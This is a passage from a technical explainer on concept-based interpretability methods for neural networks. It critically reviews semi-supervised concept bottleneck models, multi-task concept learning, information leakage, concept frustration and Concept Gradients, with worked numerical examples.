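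The abstract of the CME paper reports that a model's accuracy could improve by "over 14%" with only 30% of the concepts, while the body gives "up to 14%". Readers could easily mistake this for an improvement to the bird network.

Kazhdan and colleagues first trained a logistic regression to predict the species from the true concept labels. Its accuracy was 96.4%, partly because of how the labels were made, and the 32 concepts with the largest weights were enough for over 96%. They then replaced CME's predictions for these 32 concepts with the true values, in both the training and the test data, and retrained the second half of the substitute. The substitute's accuracy rose to more than 96%, compared with 82.7% for the original network.

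So the gain comes from supplying the correct concept values for each test bird. The explained network didn't change, and the experiment doesn't show that it could learn to predict these concepts that well. The bottleneck model, which had concept labels for all its training photographs, improved in the same way when given the true values. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude from this that the necessary concept information can't be learned from the photographs. It is safer to conclude only that this bottleneck model didn't learn it, since a model with a better architecture or more data might.

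### Bottleneck models with missing labels

Semi-supervised learning can also help to build an interpretable network from scratch. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains a bottleneck model, SSCBM, on images of which only a small share have concept labels. SSCBM represents each concept with two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the estimated probability that the concept is present. The output depends on these mixtures, which carry more information than a list of yes-or-no values.

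An image without concept labels gets provisional ones, called pseudo-labels, from its neighbours. An image encoder turns every image into a vector, and the method finds the labelled images with the most similar vectors. It averages their labels, with weights proportional to one over the distance. If the three nearest images are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and their labels for "brown wing" are 1, 0 and 1, the pseudo-label is

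$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 + 2.5 \times 1}{10 + 5 + 2.5} \approx 0.71.$$

Hu and colleagues found that a model trained on such labels alone often linked a concept to the wrong part of the image. They therefore compute a second label from the image itself. The method compares the concept's vector with the encoder's features at every position in the image, averages the similarities, and answers "present" if the average exceeds a threshold. An alignment loss penalises disagreement between the two labels. The full training objective is

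$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises wrong concepts on labelled images, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the concept and alignment terms count.

Hu and colleagues tested this on birds, other animals, white blood cells and skin lesions. With concept labels for 10% of the images, they report that the model was on average 2.44 points less accurate on concepts and 3.93 points less accurate on the task than the best model with all labels. (Their table gives 3.79 points for the task.) The average hides large differences:

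| Dataset | Concepts, 10% of labels | Concepts, all labels | Task, 10% of labels | Task, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.9% | 96.4% | 67.7% | 79.8% |
| Other animals | 96.5% | 95.9% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Blood cells | 94.0% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Skin lesions | 73.7% | 77.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |

The columns for all labels show results for a concept embedding model, the design SSCBM builds on. The missing labels lower task accuracy by 12 points on birds but do not lower it on the other animals.

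The neighbour labels may also contribute less than the description suggests. Hu and colleagues trained versions without them, which aligned the image-based label with the model's own prediction instead. With 10% of labels, concept accuracy without the neighbours was 3.6 points lower on skin lesions and 1.1 points lower on blood cells. On birds, it was slightly higher without them (91.0% against 90.9%). Removing the image-based label instead cut accuracy on birds to 80.6%, so most of the benefit there came from comparing concepts with the image.

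The "unlabelled" images in these experiments lack concept labels but keep their class labels. If Hu and colleagues used the common version of the bird concept labels, in which all photographs of a species share the same ones, then one labelled photograph per species determines the rest. One could fill in the missing labels by species and train the model as if none were missing. Testing the method on concepts that vary within a class, with each photograph labelled individually, would be more informative.

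A model that connects images and text, such as CLIP, can also supply concept labels in place of people. Hu and colleagues compared SSCBM with a bottleneck model that uses no human concept labels. The model without human labels identified 74.3% of birds, more than SSCBM did even with 20% of labels, but only 41.9% of blood cells. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes machine-made labels as noisy and often incomplete, so methods that handle missing labels are still needed.

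### When neighbours mislead

All these methods fail if the concept varies within a clump. In the first chain above, the second point scores +0.31 whether it is striped or not. More unlabelled points wouldn't correct this, and might strengthen the wrong label by filling the gap between the first two points.

With few labels, the result also depends heavily on which points are labelled. *On semi-supervised learning* (2018) reports that the error rate on one real dataset ranged from 2.8% to 24.7% depending on which examples were labelled. A single run with 100 labels could therefore give an unusually low or high error, and repeating the fit with different labelled examples is an easy way to check.

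Clumps that touch each other cause a different problem. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates a theorem by which semi-supervised learning can do as well as a learner that knows the clumps in advance, provided that the gaps between them are larger than a constant times

$$\left(\frac{(\log m)^2}{m}\right)^{1/N},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples and $N$ the number of dimensions. Leaving the logarithm aside, halving this gap takes four times as many examples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. Activation vectors often have hundreds of dimensions, so the guarantee is useful only if the gaps are wide or the vectors effectively fill far fewer dimensions.

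*Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) calculates how much unlabelled examples help when the data form Gaussian clusters. If the clusters overlap heavily, unlabelled examples add almost nothing to the labelled ones. If they hardly overlap, an algorithm can find them without labels, and a few labels are needed only to name them. Using both kinds of data is clearly better than using either alone only in a narrow range between these cases. The dSprites networks are probably close to the second case, since their training had already separated the classes.

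SSCBM measures similarity with an encoder trained on ImageNet, which consists of everyday photographs. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the neighbours this encoder finds are poor guides for medical scans. On ultrasound scans of the placenta with 10% of labels, SSCBM got 73.8% of concepts right, compared with 77.5% for an ordinary bottleneck model. Yang and colleagues' own model finds neighbours using features that it keeps updating as it trains on the scans. This change alone raised its concept accuracy from 73.6% to 80.6%.

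CME looks for neighbours among the explained network's own activations. If a method uses neighbours from another encoder's space instead, the labels it assigns may reflect which examples are close together in that space, and the concept map would then partly describe the encoder rather than the network being explained.

The tests on skin images by Yang and colleagues also show that high concept accuracy can mean little. SSCBM got 88.0% of the concept labels right, but it ranked an image with a concept above one without it only 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the concepts are rare in these images, like the orange bills discussed earlier.

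Theory offers no general protection against such failures. Mey and Loog (2019), in their survey *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, report that for a common family of classifiers, there is always some possible labelling of the unlabelled points for which the semi-supervised version does worse than the supervised one. They also discuss an argument that the arrangement of the features can carry information about the label if the label causes the features, as shape and size cause the pixels of a sprite, but not if the features cause the label, at least when the mechanism that produces the label is independent of the one that produces the features.

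A practical safeguard is to fit an ordinary classifier to the same few labels and compare it with the concept map on labelled examples held out from both. A comparison of this kind on bird data led Kazhdan and colleagues to abandon label spreading.

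## Does training on several concepts at once help?

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks, so labels for one concept can help it learn another. Kazhdan and colleagues cite a semi-supervised version, but their method, CME, treats each concept "as a separate, independent task", so its results provide no evidence that concepts are easier to learn together.

### One body, several outputs

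The most common design is hard parameter sharing. All concepts share the first layers of the map, called the body $s$, and each concept has its own output layer $o_i$:

$$g_i(h) = o_i(s(h)), \qquad L = \sum_i w_i L_i.$$

$L_i$ measures the errors on concept $i$, and $w_i$ sets how much they count. For a layer with 1,000 units and 20 concepts, twenty separate networks with 100 hidden units each have about 2 million parameters in total, while a single network with a shared body of 100 hidden units has about 102,000. If each concept has 50 labels, all 1,000 labels help to fit the shared body.

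Training on several concepts at once can only help if the concepts share parameters. With a separate CAV for each concept, changing one concept's weights has no effect on another's loss, so minimising the sum of the losses gives the same CAVs as fitting them one by one.

Whether sharing helps also depends on which concepts share the body. The two hidden units that detected stripes in the four animals also make "lion" easy to learn, since one of them is active only for the lion. But they aren't enough for "predator", because they don't distinguish the tiger from the zebra. Adding a third hidden unit that copies $h_1$ would fix this. Related concepts can therefore share a small body, but unrelated ones need more hidden units.

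When concepts compete for the same weights, researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy negative transfer. *CRLoMTL* (2026) describes a common warning sign, a negative inner product between the gradients of two losses:

$$\nabla L_i \cdot \nabla L_j < 0.$$

Suppose the gradients for two concepts are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their inner product is −0.8, so a small gradient step that improves the first concept makes the second worse. A step on the summed loss improves both, but only a fifth as fast as separate steps would. Data imbalance can also interfere with joint training. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) notes that a task with far more examples can dominate the updates.

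Comparing gradients could show in advance which concepts to train together. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training, but only when the tasks share training examples. The comparison stops being informative below an overlap of about 30%. If concept maps are trained on a separate set of pictures for each concept, as in TCAV, their gradients may differ only because the pictures do.

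### Training the map or training the network

Joint training can mean freezing the network being explained and training only the map on several concepts, which leaves that network unchanged. It can also mean training the network itself on its task and the concepts together. This produces a new network, and as with a bottleneck model, the explanation can apply only to that new network.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues do the first in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025). They noticed that CAVs for concepts that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities, point in similar directions. To see why, suppose a beard moves the activations along $(1, 0)$ and a necktie moves them along $(0, 1)$. If 80% of bearded people wear a necktie and 20% of the others do, the difference of averages for "beard" is $(1, 0.6)$. If half the people are bearded, the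 difference for "necktie" is $(0.6, 1)$, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.88. Adding the "beard" vector to the activations would therefore also add 60% of the shift that a necktie causes.

Their remedy is to train all the CAVs together with a penalty on the similarity between them:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert C C^\top - I \rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the CAVs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all CAVs are at right angles. In two image networks, the CAVs became nearly or completely orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, and they separated images with and without each concept almost as well as before.

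In the example, right angles are correct because the two concepts move the activations independently. But if the network encodes beards and ties along overlapping directions, the penalty hides the overlap, and the result is better for editing one concept at a time than for describing the network.

A shared body tends to do the opposite. Once it contains a good detector for beards, the output layer for "necktie" can rely on that detector instead of detecting ties, especially if few ties are labelled. A separate map for neckties could learn the same shortcut, but it would have to do so without the beard labels. Testing on bearded people without ties would show whether a map has learned this shortcut.

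Koh and colleagues provide limited evidence that sharing helps when training the network itself. When they added the bird concepts as extra outputs of a standard network, its species errors fell from 17.5% to 16.2%. However, the network could still name the species without using its concept outputs.

### Concepts for fraud detection

Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, trained a network to detect fraudulent online payments and explain its decisions to fraud analysts. Its shared layers lead to 14 concepts, such as "suspicious items", and the final layer computes the decision from the concept scores. The loss is

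$$L = \alpha L_{\text{decision}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{concepts}},$$

so a larger $\alpha$ favours catching fraud over getting the concepts right.

The dataset had about 6 million transactions, but experts had labelled the concepts for only 1,300. The rest got their labels from the fraud rules that the payment system already applied. If a customer triggered the rule for trying many different cards in a week, for example, the transaction got the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". These labels took little effort to produce but often differed from the experts' labels.

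Baseline models trained on 842 expert-labelled transactions caught at most about 15% of fraud when allowed to flag 5% of legitimate payments. Training on 4.8 million transactions with noisy concept labels raised this above 50%. But mean average precision on concepts, which measures how well a model ranks present concepts above absent ones, fell from above 50% in the best baseline models to between 20% and 30%. Belém and colleagues then froze the shared layers and retrained the rest on expert labels. Most of these models still caught about as much fraud, and those given enough expert labels recovered to between 45% and 60% mean average precision on concepts.

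The abstract reports improvements of 417.8% for decisions and 9.26% for concepts. Both are relative to the baseline, so the first means the share of fraud caught rose from about 15% to about 78%. Most of this gain probably came from training the better models on thousands of times more transactions with correct fraud labels, rather than from the concepts. No network was trained on the same transactions for fraud alone, so the comparison also can't show whether learning the concepts helped or hurt fraud detection.

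*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), a later study from the same company, includes such a comparison on a similar dataset. At the same rate of false alarms, an ordinary neural network caught 65.6% of fraud and a concept bottleneck model caught 60.6%. Requiring the decision to go through the concepts therefore seems to have reduced the share of fraud caught by about five percentage points.

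### Leakage

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a concept bottleneck model, whose first half predicts concepts from the input and whose second half predicts the label from those concepts. Independent training fits the second half on the true concept labels, while sequential training fits it on the trained first half's predictions. Joint training fits both halves at once, using the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. Joint models misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with about 24% for the other two, and made slightly fewer concept errors (3.1% against 3.4%).

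This apparent success for joint training can also come from leakage, which is when a concept score carries information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose "striped" is the only concept in a bottleneck model for the four animals. With yes-or-no values, the model can't tell a tiger from a zebra. But if the "striped" score is 0.9 for tigers, 0.7 for zebras, 0.3 for cows and 0.1 for lions, it is on the correct side of 0.5 every time and also identifies the animal.

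Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing how much the predicted score $\hat c_i$ and the true label $c_i$ reveal about the output $y$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$H(y)$ is the information needed to specify the output, and $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. With four equally common animals, $H(y)$ is 2 bits. The true label for "striped" supplies 1 bit and the leaky score supplies 2 bits, so the leakage is $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. A second measure does the same for information about other concepts.

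Concept accuracy can miss leakage completely. On one set of artificial images, two models jointly trained with different values of $\lambda$ both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, the model with the smaller $\lambda$ was 67 points less accurate than an output layer trained on true concepts, while the other model lost no accuracy. In the animal example, a user who corrects a zebra's "striped" score from 0.7 to 1 might change the model's prediction from zebra to tiger.

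In 14 of the 15 comparisons, leakage increased when the list of concepts was incomplete. A larger $\lambda$ reduced leakage but didn't remove it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design that passes on only yes-or-no values, which would make the tiger and the zebra indistinguishable again.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is therefore worth having. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck model identified 47.6% of birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its training penalized wrong outputs when all concepts were set to their true values, and correcting its concepts improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species were also among the strict model's five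 largest.

This is a good reason to use such a model, but a weaker reason to consider the model explained. The five largest weights may agree while hundreds of smaller ones account for much of its output, and the 26 extra points of accuracy come from information not captured by any concept.

### Imitating an existing model

Bento and colleagues avoid changing the fraud detector. ConceptDistil trains a second network to predict concepts and imitate the detector's score together. Its concept part uses hard parameter sharing, with common layers followed by separate layers for each concept. Another part computes a weight $a_i$ for each concept from the transaction, and the imitated score is

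$$\hat y = \sum_i a_i \hat c_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

Experts labelled 2,643 transactions with concepts, and classifiers trained on 1,934 of these labelled 460,000 more. The table shows results for two detectors, LightGBM (a collection of decision trees) and a neural network. Fidelity here is one minus the average difference between the detector's score and the imitation's, so 97% means the imitation is off by 0.03 on average. Concept AUC is the chance that a transaction with a concept scores higher for that concept than one without it.

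| Training | Fidelity, LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity, neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93.3% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Concepts only | – | 78.1% | – | 78.1% |
| Both together | 91.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% | 77.2% |
| Concepts first, then imitation | 88.1% | 78.1% | 94.7% | 78.1% |

Training on the concept and imitation tasks together did worse on each task than training on that task alone. Bento and colleagues attribute the loss in concept accuracy to "task contamination", meaning that the imitation task moves the concept scores away from their labels. That loss is one or two points on 506 test transactions, so it may be partly due to chance. Joint training improved fidelity by 2.4 to 3.4 points over training in two stages, but leakage into the concept scores could produce the same gain.

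The table doesn't test whether learning several concepts together helps, because the concepts-only model also shares layers between concepts. A fair test would compare that model with one network per concept.

The weights are a bigger problem for the explanation. They depend on the whole transaction, so they can carry information that the concepts lack. The same concept scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a fraud score of 0.5 with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.2 with weights of 0.125 and 0.875. The weights also can't be negative, so "good customer history" can never count against fraud, even though it is twice as common among legitimate payments. Since ConceptDistil takes the transaction as input instead of the detector's activations, it can't show what the detector encodes.

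### Sharing concepts between classifiers

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains several classifiers with one set of concepts, learned without concept labels. An encoder compresses each image to a few numbers, one per concept, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. A mask of zeros and ones selects the numbers relevant to each classifier, and a small decision tree uses them to predict that classifier's output. All these parts are trained together, with penalties for complicated trees and for masks that select many numbers. People then name each concept by changing its number and looking at how the reconstructed image changes.

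The main test used pictures of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5, and four classifiers. The method found concepts for the individual digits and mostly matched them to the right classifiers. The trees agreed with the classifier for the first digit on 96.0% of pictures, with the one for odd or even numbers on 95.3%, and with the one for whether the last two digits match on 94.5%. For the sum of the digits, agreement was only 73.2%, up from 51.6% before extra training on images from the decoder.

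Pan and colleagues also froze the concepts and fitted only a new mask and tree for each of two new classifiers, reaching 92.0% and 67.0%. Reusing concepts saves work, but they didn't compare the shared concepts with a separate set for each classifier. The encoder reads the input, as ConceptDistil does, so the concepts may describe the pictures better than they describe the classifiers.

### When a relevant concept is missing

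Leaving out a concept can also distort the ones that are included. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who knows only two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But going deeper underground brings the traveller closer to both, which they can't explain without the concept of depth.

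The effect on accuracy is easiest to see with one known concept $k$ and one hidden concept $u$. Let the output be "yes" when $k + u > 0$, and let $u = rk + e$, where $k$ and $e$ are independent standard normal variables. For $r > -1$, their formula for the best accuracy possible from the known concepts reduces to

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(1 + r).$$

This is 75% if the concepts are unrelated ($r = 0$), 81% if $r = 0.5$, and 65% if $r = -0.5$. When $r = -0.5$, a high $k$ tends to occur with a low $u$, so their effects partly cancel.

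Parisini and colleagues look for a contradiction among three directions in activation space: CAV-like directions for two known concepts, and a hidden direction that a sparse autoencoder discovers without labels. They call two directions similar if small steps along both tend to push a classifier's output the same way. The three are frustrated if, for example, the hidden direction is similar to both known concepts but those concepts oppose each other. In 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate, both on the task and in predicting the known concepts, when the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they reinforced them. An ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases.

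They then tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and intensity as the missing one. The other was telling gulls from terns, with wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two. The activations came from frozen networks, so joint training changed only the directions for reading the concepts.

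The evidence for the measure is weak. Both results have a p-value of 0.049 from ten runs with overlapping training data, and Parisini and colleagues chose concepts they already knew to conflict. Their definition also makes frustration impossible for a linear classifier. Such a classifier's gradient has the same direction everywhere, so if the hidden direction pushes the output the same way as both concepts, the concepts can't oppose each other. In the artificial data, the best classifier has a flat boundary, so any frustration there must come from imperfections in the trained classifier.

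## How is a concept's influence measured when the map is curved?

TCAV measures a concept's influence with a derivative along the CAV. A curved map has no fixed direction along which to take that derivative, and TCAR doesn't measure influence. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps TCAV's derivative but lets the direction vary. Its method, also called Concept Gradient (CG), estimates how much the output changes per unit of change in the concept.

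### From one unit to many

Suppose the layer has a single unit, so that $h$ is one number, the concept is $c = g(h)$ and the output is $y = f_2(h)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dy}{dc} = \frac{dy}{dh} \cdot \frac{dh}{dc} = \frac{f_2'(h)}{g'(h)}.$$

If a small increase in $h$ raises the concept by twice that amount and the output by six times that amount, the output rises by 3 per unit of concept.

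With many units, there is no single slope to divide by. A small change $\delta$ in the activation vector changes the concept by $\nabla g \cdot \delta$, and infinitely many choices of $\delta$ raise it by one. In an example from Bai and colleagues, $h_1$ is an object's colour, $h_2$ is its shape, and the output is $h_1 - h_2$. Raising colour by 1 and shape by $\alpha$ changes the output by $1 - \alpha$, which can be any number depending on $\alpha$. To measure the effect of colour alone, $\alpha$ has to be zero.

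They therefore choose the smallest change that raises the concept by one, which is $\nabla g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert^2$. Mathematicians call this the pseudo-inverse of the gradient, a substitute for division that also works for vectors and non-square matrices. For one concept and class $k$, the result is

$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \frac{\nabla g(h) \cdot \nabla f_{2,k}(h)}{\lVert \nabla g(h) \rVert^2}.$$

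If the output depends on the activations only through the concept, every choice of $\delta$ gives the same result and CG is the exact derivative. Otherwise, CG assumes that the concept changes by the shortest route.

The four animals show what a varying direction adds. The curved map $g(h) = (2h_1 - 1)(2h_2 - 1)$ returns 1 for the tiger and the zebra, and −1 for the lion and the cow. Here is the effect of stripes on each animal's own class score:

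| Animal | Gradient of the concept map | Gradient of the animal's score | CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | 0.5 |
| Zebra | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Lion | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Cow | (−2, 2) | (1, −1) | −0.5 |

More stripes raise the scores for tiger and zebra and lower those for lion and cow, as they should. No CAV could give this result, because the tiger and zebra scores have opposite gradients and any fixed direction that raises one lowers the other.

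CG is still a derivative, so it only describes tiny changes. For the cow, the effect of stripes on the zebra score is $(-2, 2) \cdot (1, 1) / 8 = 0$, even though moving the cow all the way to the zebra's position would raise that score from 0 to 1. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes call for interventions, such as RCAV's finite step.

### Linear maps and the squared norm

For a linear map $g(h) = w \cdot h + b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and CG becomes

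$$\text{CG}_k(h) = \frac{w \cdot \nabla f_{2,k}(h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \frac{S_k(h)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $S_k$ is TCAV's sensitivity. The two always have the same sign, so a TCAV score, which only counts signs, comes out the same either way. Their sizes can differ a lot, as Bai and colleagues show with a network that computes $y = 0.1x_0 + x_1$. The concepts are the two inputs themselves, so their true influences are 0.1 and 1. The hidden layer stores the first input at a hundredth of its size, $h_0 = 0.01x_0$, and the second unchanged. In terms of this layer, the output is $10h_0 + h_1$, with gradient $(10, 1)$:

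| Concept | Gradient of the concept | Inner product with (10, 1) | Divided by the norm | Divided by the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 = 100h_0$ | (100, 0) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| $x_1 = h_1$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the norm, as TCAV does, makes the first concept look ten times as influential as the second, even though it is only a tenth as influential. Dividing by the squared norm recovers the true values.

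CG is independent of scaling here because each concept depends on only one unit, but this doesn't hold in general. If the concept is $h_1 + h_2$ and the output is $h_1$, CG is 0.5. If the network instead stores the first activation at a tenth of its size and the next layer multiplies it by ten, CG becomes $100/101 \approx 0.99$, although the network's outputs haven't changed. CG changes because the shortest route depends on the scale at which the network stores its activations. Bai and colleagues leave a method without this dependence to future work.

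The size of CG also depends on the units of the concept, which are clear for a number like $x_0$ but not for "striped". A typical classifier computes a score and then converts it to a probability $p$. Using the probability instead of the score multiplies CG by $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 when $p = 0.5$ and about 101 when $p = 0.99$. This factor is always positive, so the sign of CG is more reliable than its size.

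### Choosing a layer by unfreezing

To get a curved map, Bai and colleagues copy the explained network and retrain the copy to predict concepts. They first freeze everything except the last layer, train until the copy stops improving, and measure its concept accuracy on held-out examples. Then they unfreeze the preceding layer and repeat. When accuracy no longer rises, they stop and compute CG at the layer just below the retrained part, where the copy and the explained network still have the same activations.

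One reason for stopping there is that later layers may have discarded information the concept map needs. The other is that earlier layers often contain the same information in several places. Suppose two units both carry the strength of the stripes, and the output equals the first. If the concept map reads only the second, the gradients of the output and the map are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so CG is 0 even though the output equals the strength of the stripes. A map that averages the two units has the gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$ and gives the correct answer, 1. Both maps predict the concept perfectly, so their accuracy doesn't show which one gives the correct CG.

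In the 2022 experiments on birds, the best layer was the one where accuracy levelled off. The conference version, *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023), reports that results were best at the penultimate layer, and that retraining more layers could improve the concept predictions without improving the influence scores. The stopping rule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't reliably find the best layer.

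### A test with a known answer

In the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues trained a small network on a function whose concept influences they knew:

$$c_0 = \sin(0.5388\,x_0), \quad c_1 = \sin(0.9198\,x_1), \quad y = 0.3633\,c_0 + 0.2271\,c_1.$$

The correct influences are 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. CG had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for CAVs in the best of three hidden layers. The square roots of these errors are about 0.06 and 0.19, so the typical CAV error is large relative to the correct influences.

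The test favours CG in several ways. The CG concept maps were separate networks trained on the raw inputs, so they did not depend on finding the concepts in the hidden layers. The researchers scored the CAVs by dividing by the plain norm, which gives the wrong units even for a perfectly linear concept. They also left out the last hidden layer because the CAV score there would be the same for every input, even though the correct answer is also constant there.

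The example is also a weak test of curved boundaries. Both inputs range from −1.65 to 1.65, where each sine only rises, so a flat boundary at zero perfectly separates positive from negative values of each concept. The curve affects only how fast each concept changes. The conference version omits this test.

### Ranking the concepts of a bird

The main test used CUB, with the usual 112 attributes as concepts. For each test photograph, Bai and colleagues ranked the concepts by their influence on the species output and took the top 30. Recall@30 is the share of the bird's labelled concepts that appear in that top 30. Picking 30 concepts at random would give a recall of about 0.27.

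| Explained network | TCAV, 2022 | CG, 2022 | CAV per photo, 2023 | CG per photo, 2023 | TCAV per species, 2023 | CG per species, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.735 | 0.982 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.615 | 0.978 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.722 | 0.976 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

CG wins every comparison, but its lead varies a lot. In 2022, it was 25 to 36 points. In 2023, it averaged 7.9 points when scored by photo and 21.7 when scored by species. The labels probably explain the drop in the per-photo scores. The earlier version gave all photos of a species the same labels, while the later one labels each photo separately and uses a majority vote only for species.

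In the introduction to the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues also put the gap between the best results at only 6%, which doesn't fit the paper's table. According to the text, CAVs did best in the final layer, where they are equivalent to CG, and their best result there matched CG's worst. The graph for Inception-v3 shows CG's recall on a scale that starts at about 0.86, so the best CAV result must have been well above the 0.735 in the table. The 6% presumably refers to that result. If so, much of the 25-point gap comes from comparing CG with a weaker version of the linear method.

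Dividing by the squared norm made almost no difference to per-photo recall, which stayed between 0.601 and 0.612 with the plain norm, no norm, or the norms of both gradients. The per-species results were identical because that score depends only on signs. Any advantage CG has on birds therefore comes from the retrained copy. Duplicating some of the copy's layers to make it more flexible didn't make it more accurate, and per-photo recall fell slightly.

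### Why recall doesn't measure use

The bird labels record only what each bird looks like, although Bai and colleagues describe them as the true importance of each concept. If a network recognised albatrosses by the bill alone, a perfect measure of influence would credit only the bill, and its recall against the labels would be poor because they also include the albatross's other features.

A map can even reach perfect recall without finding any concept. Suppose the species averages form the regular simplex described earlier, and the score for species $k$ is $\mu_k \cdot h$. A "black wings" map could add up the scores of the $m$ species labelled as having black wings. Its gradient $w$ is then the sum of their averages. In a simplex, this makes the numerator of CG, $w \cdot \mu_k$, positive for those species and negative for the rest. If every concept's map is built this way, each species'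 labelled concepts all rank above the others, so recall is perfect. But the "black wings" map only encodes which species have that label, and the network may never have computed wing colour. A retrained copy of a species classifier could easily learn this shortcut when all birds of a species share their labels. The per-photo results from 2023 are less vulnerable to it, and they show a much smaller lead.

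The copy's frozen layers are the explained network's own, but its retrained layers can combine activations in ways the explained network never does. Bai and colleagues tested how much the choice of concept map affects the result by computing CG at the pixels, where maps of any design can be compared. For Inception-v3, recall@30 was 0.872 with a retrained copy, 0.535 with a ResNet-50 and 0.486 with a VGG16. Starting the copy from general ImageNet weights instead of the explained network's weights reduced recall@30 to 0.577, although that map still got 92% of the concepts right. They conclude that the map should resemble the explained network. I think that's sensible, but these results also mean that two fairly accurate maps can lead to very different explanations of the same network.

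CG was also tested outside image recognition, on records of 1,700 heart attack patients. The network being explained predicts death from 112 measurements, and the concepts are eleven complications, such as a second heart attack. CG ranked the second heart attack first and chest pain last, which fits the medical literature. It gave chronic heart failure a high score of 3.27, while the linear method gave it −1.26. But CG scored a rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, at 1.62, below an irregular heartbeat at 2.29, while the linear method ranked the rupture first. The medical literature describes what kills patients, but a network could predict deaths well without relying on the same factors.

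Later work has used similar measures. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) trains linear CAVs with help from a model that connects images and text, and reports better quality than earlier methods, including CG. One of its two quality measures is how closely a CAV aligns with the gradient of a class that should be related to the concept. A language model decides which classes should be related by comparing the names of the concept and the class, so this measure favors plausible associations whether or not the network relies on them.

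### One concept at a time or all at once?

Applying the pseudo-inverse to all concepts together reduced recall@30 on the birds from 0.982 to 0.315, not far above the 0.27 expected from random picking, even though this seems like the more careful option because it accounts for correlations between concepts. In the 2023 version, recall was 0.345 per photo and 0.409 per species.

Bai and colleagues explain this with the output $y = x_0 + x_1$ and two overlapping concepts, $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Taken separately, the concepts have influences of 1 and 1.09 (the paper gives 1.01 for the second, but $1.1/1.01$ is 1.09). Taken together, they determine the output exactly:

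$$y = -9c_0 + 10c_1.$$

The first concept now has a strongly negative influence because the joint calculation measures the effect of raising $c_0$ while $c_1$ stays the same. If $x_0$ rises by 1, $x_1$ must fall by 10 to keep $c_1$ constant, and the output falls by 9. The separate calculation lets the other concept change too.

Such results are also sensitive to small errors in the maps. If the map for the second concept were slightly wrong and returned $x_0 + 0.05x_1$, the influences would jump to −19 and 20. The more two concepts overlap, the closer their gradients are to parallel and the more a small error changes the influences. Many of the 112 bird attributes overlap, since a bird with a black back often has black wings.

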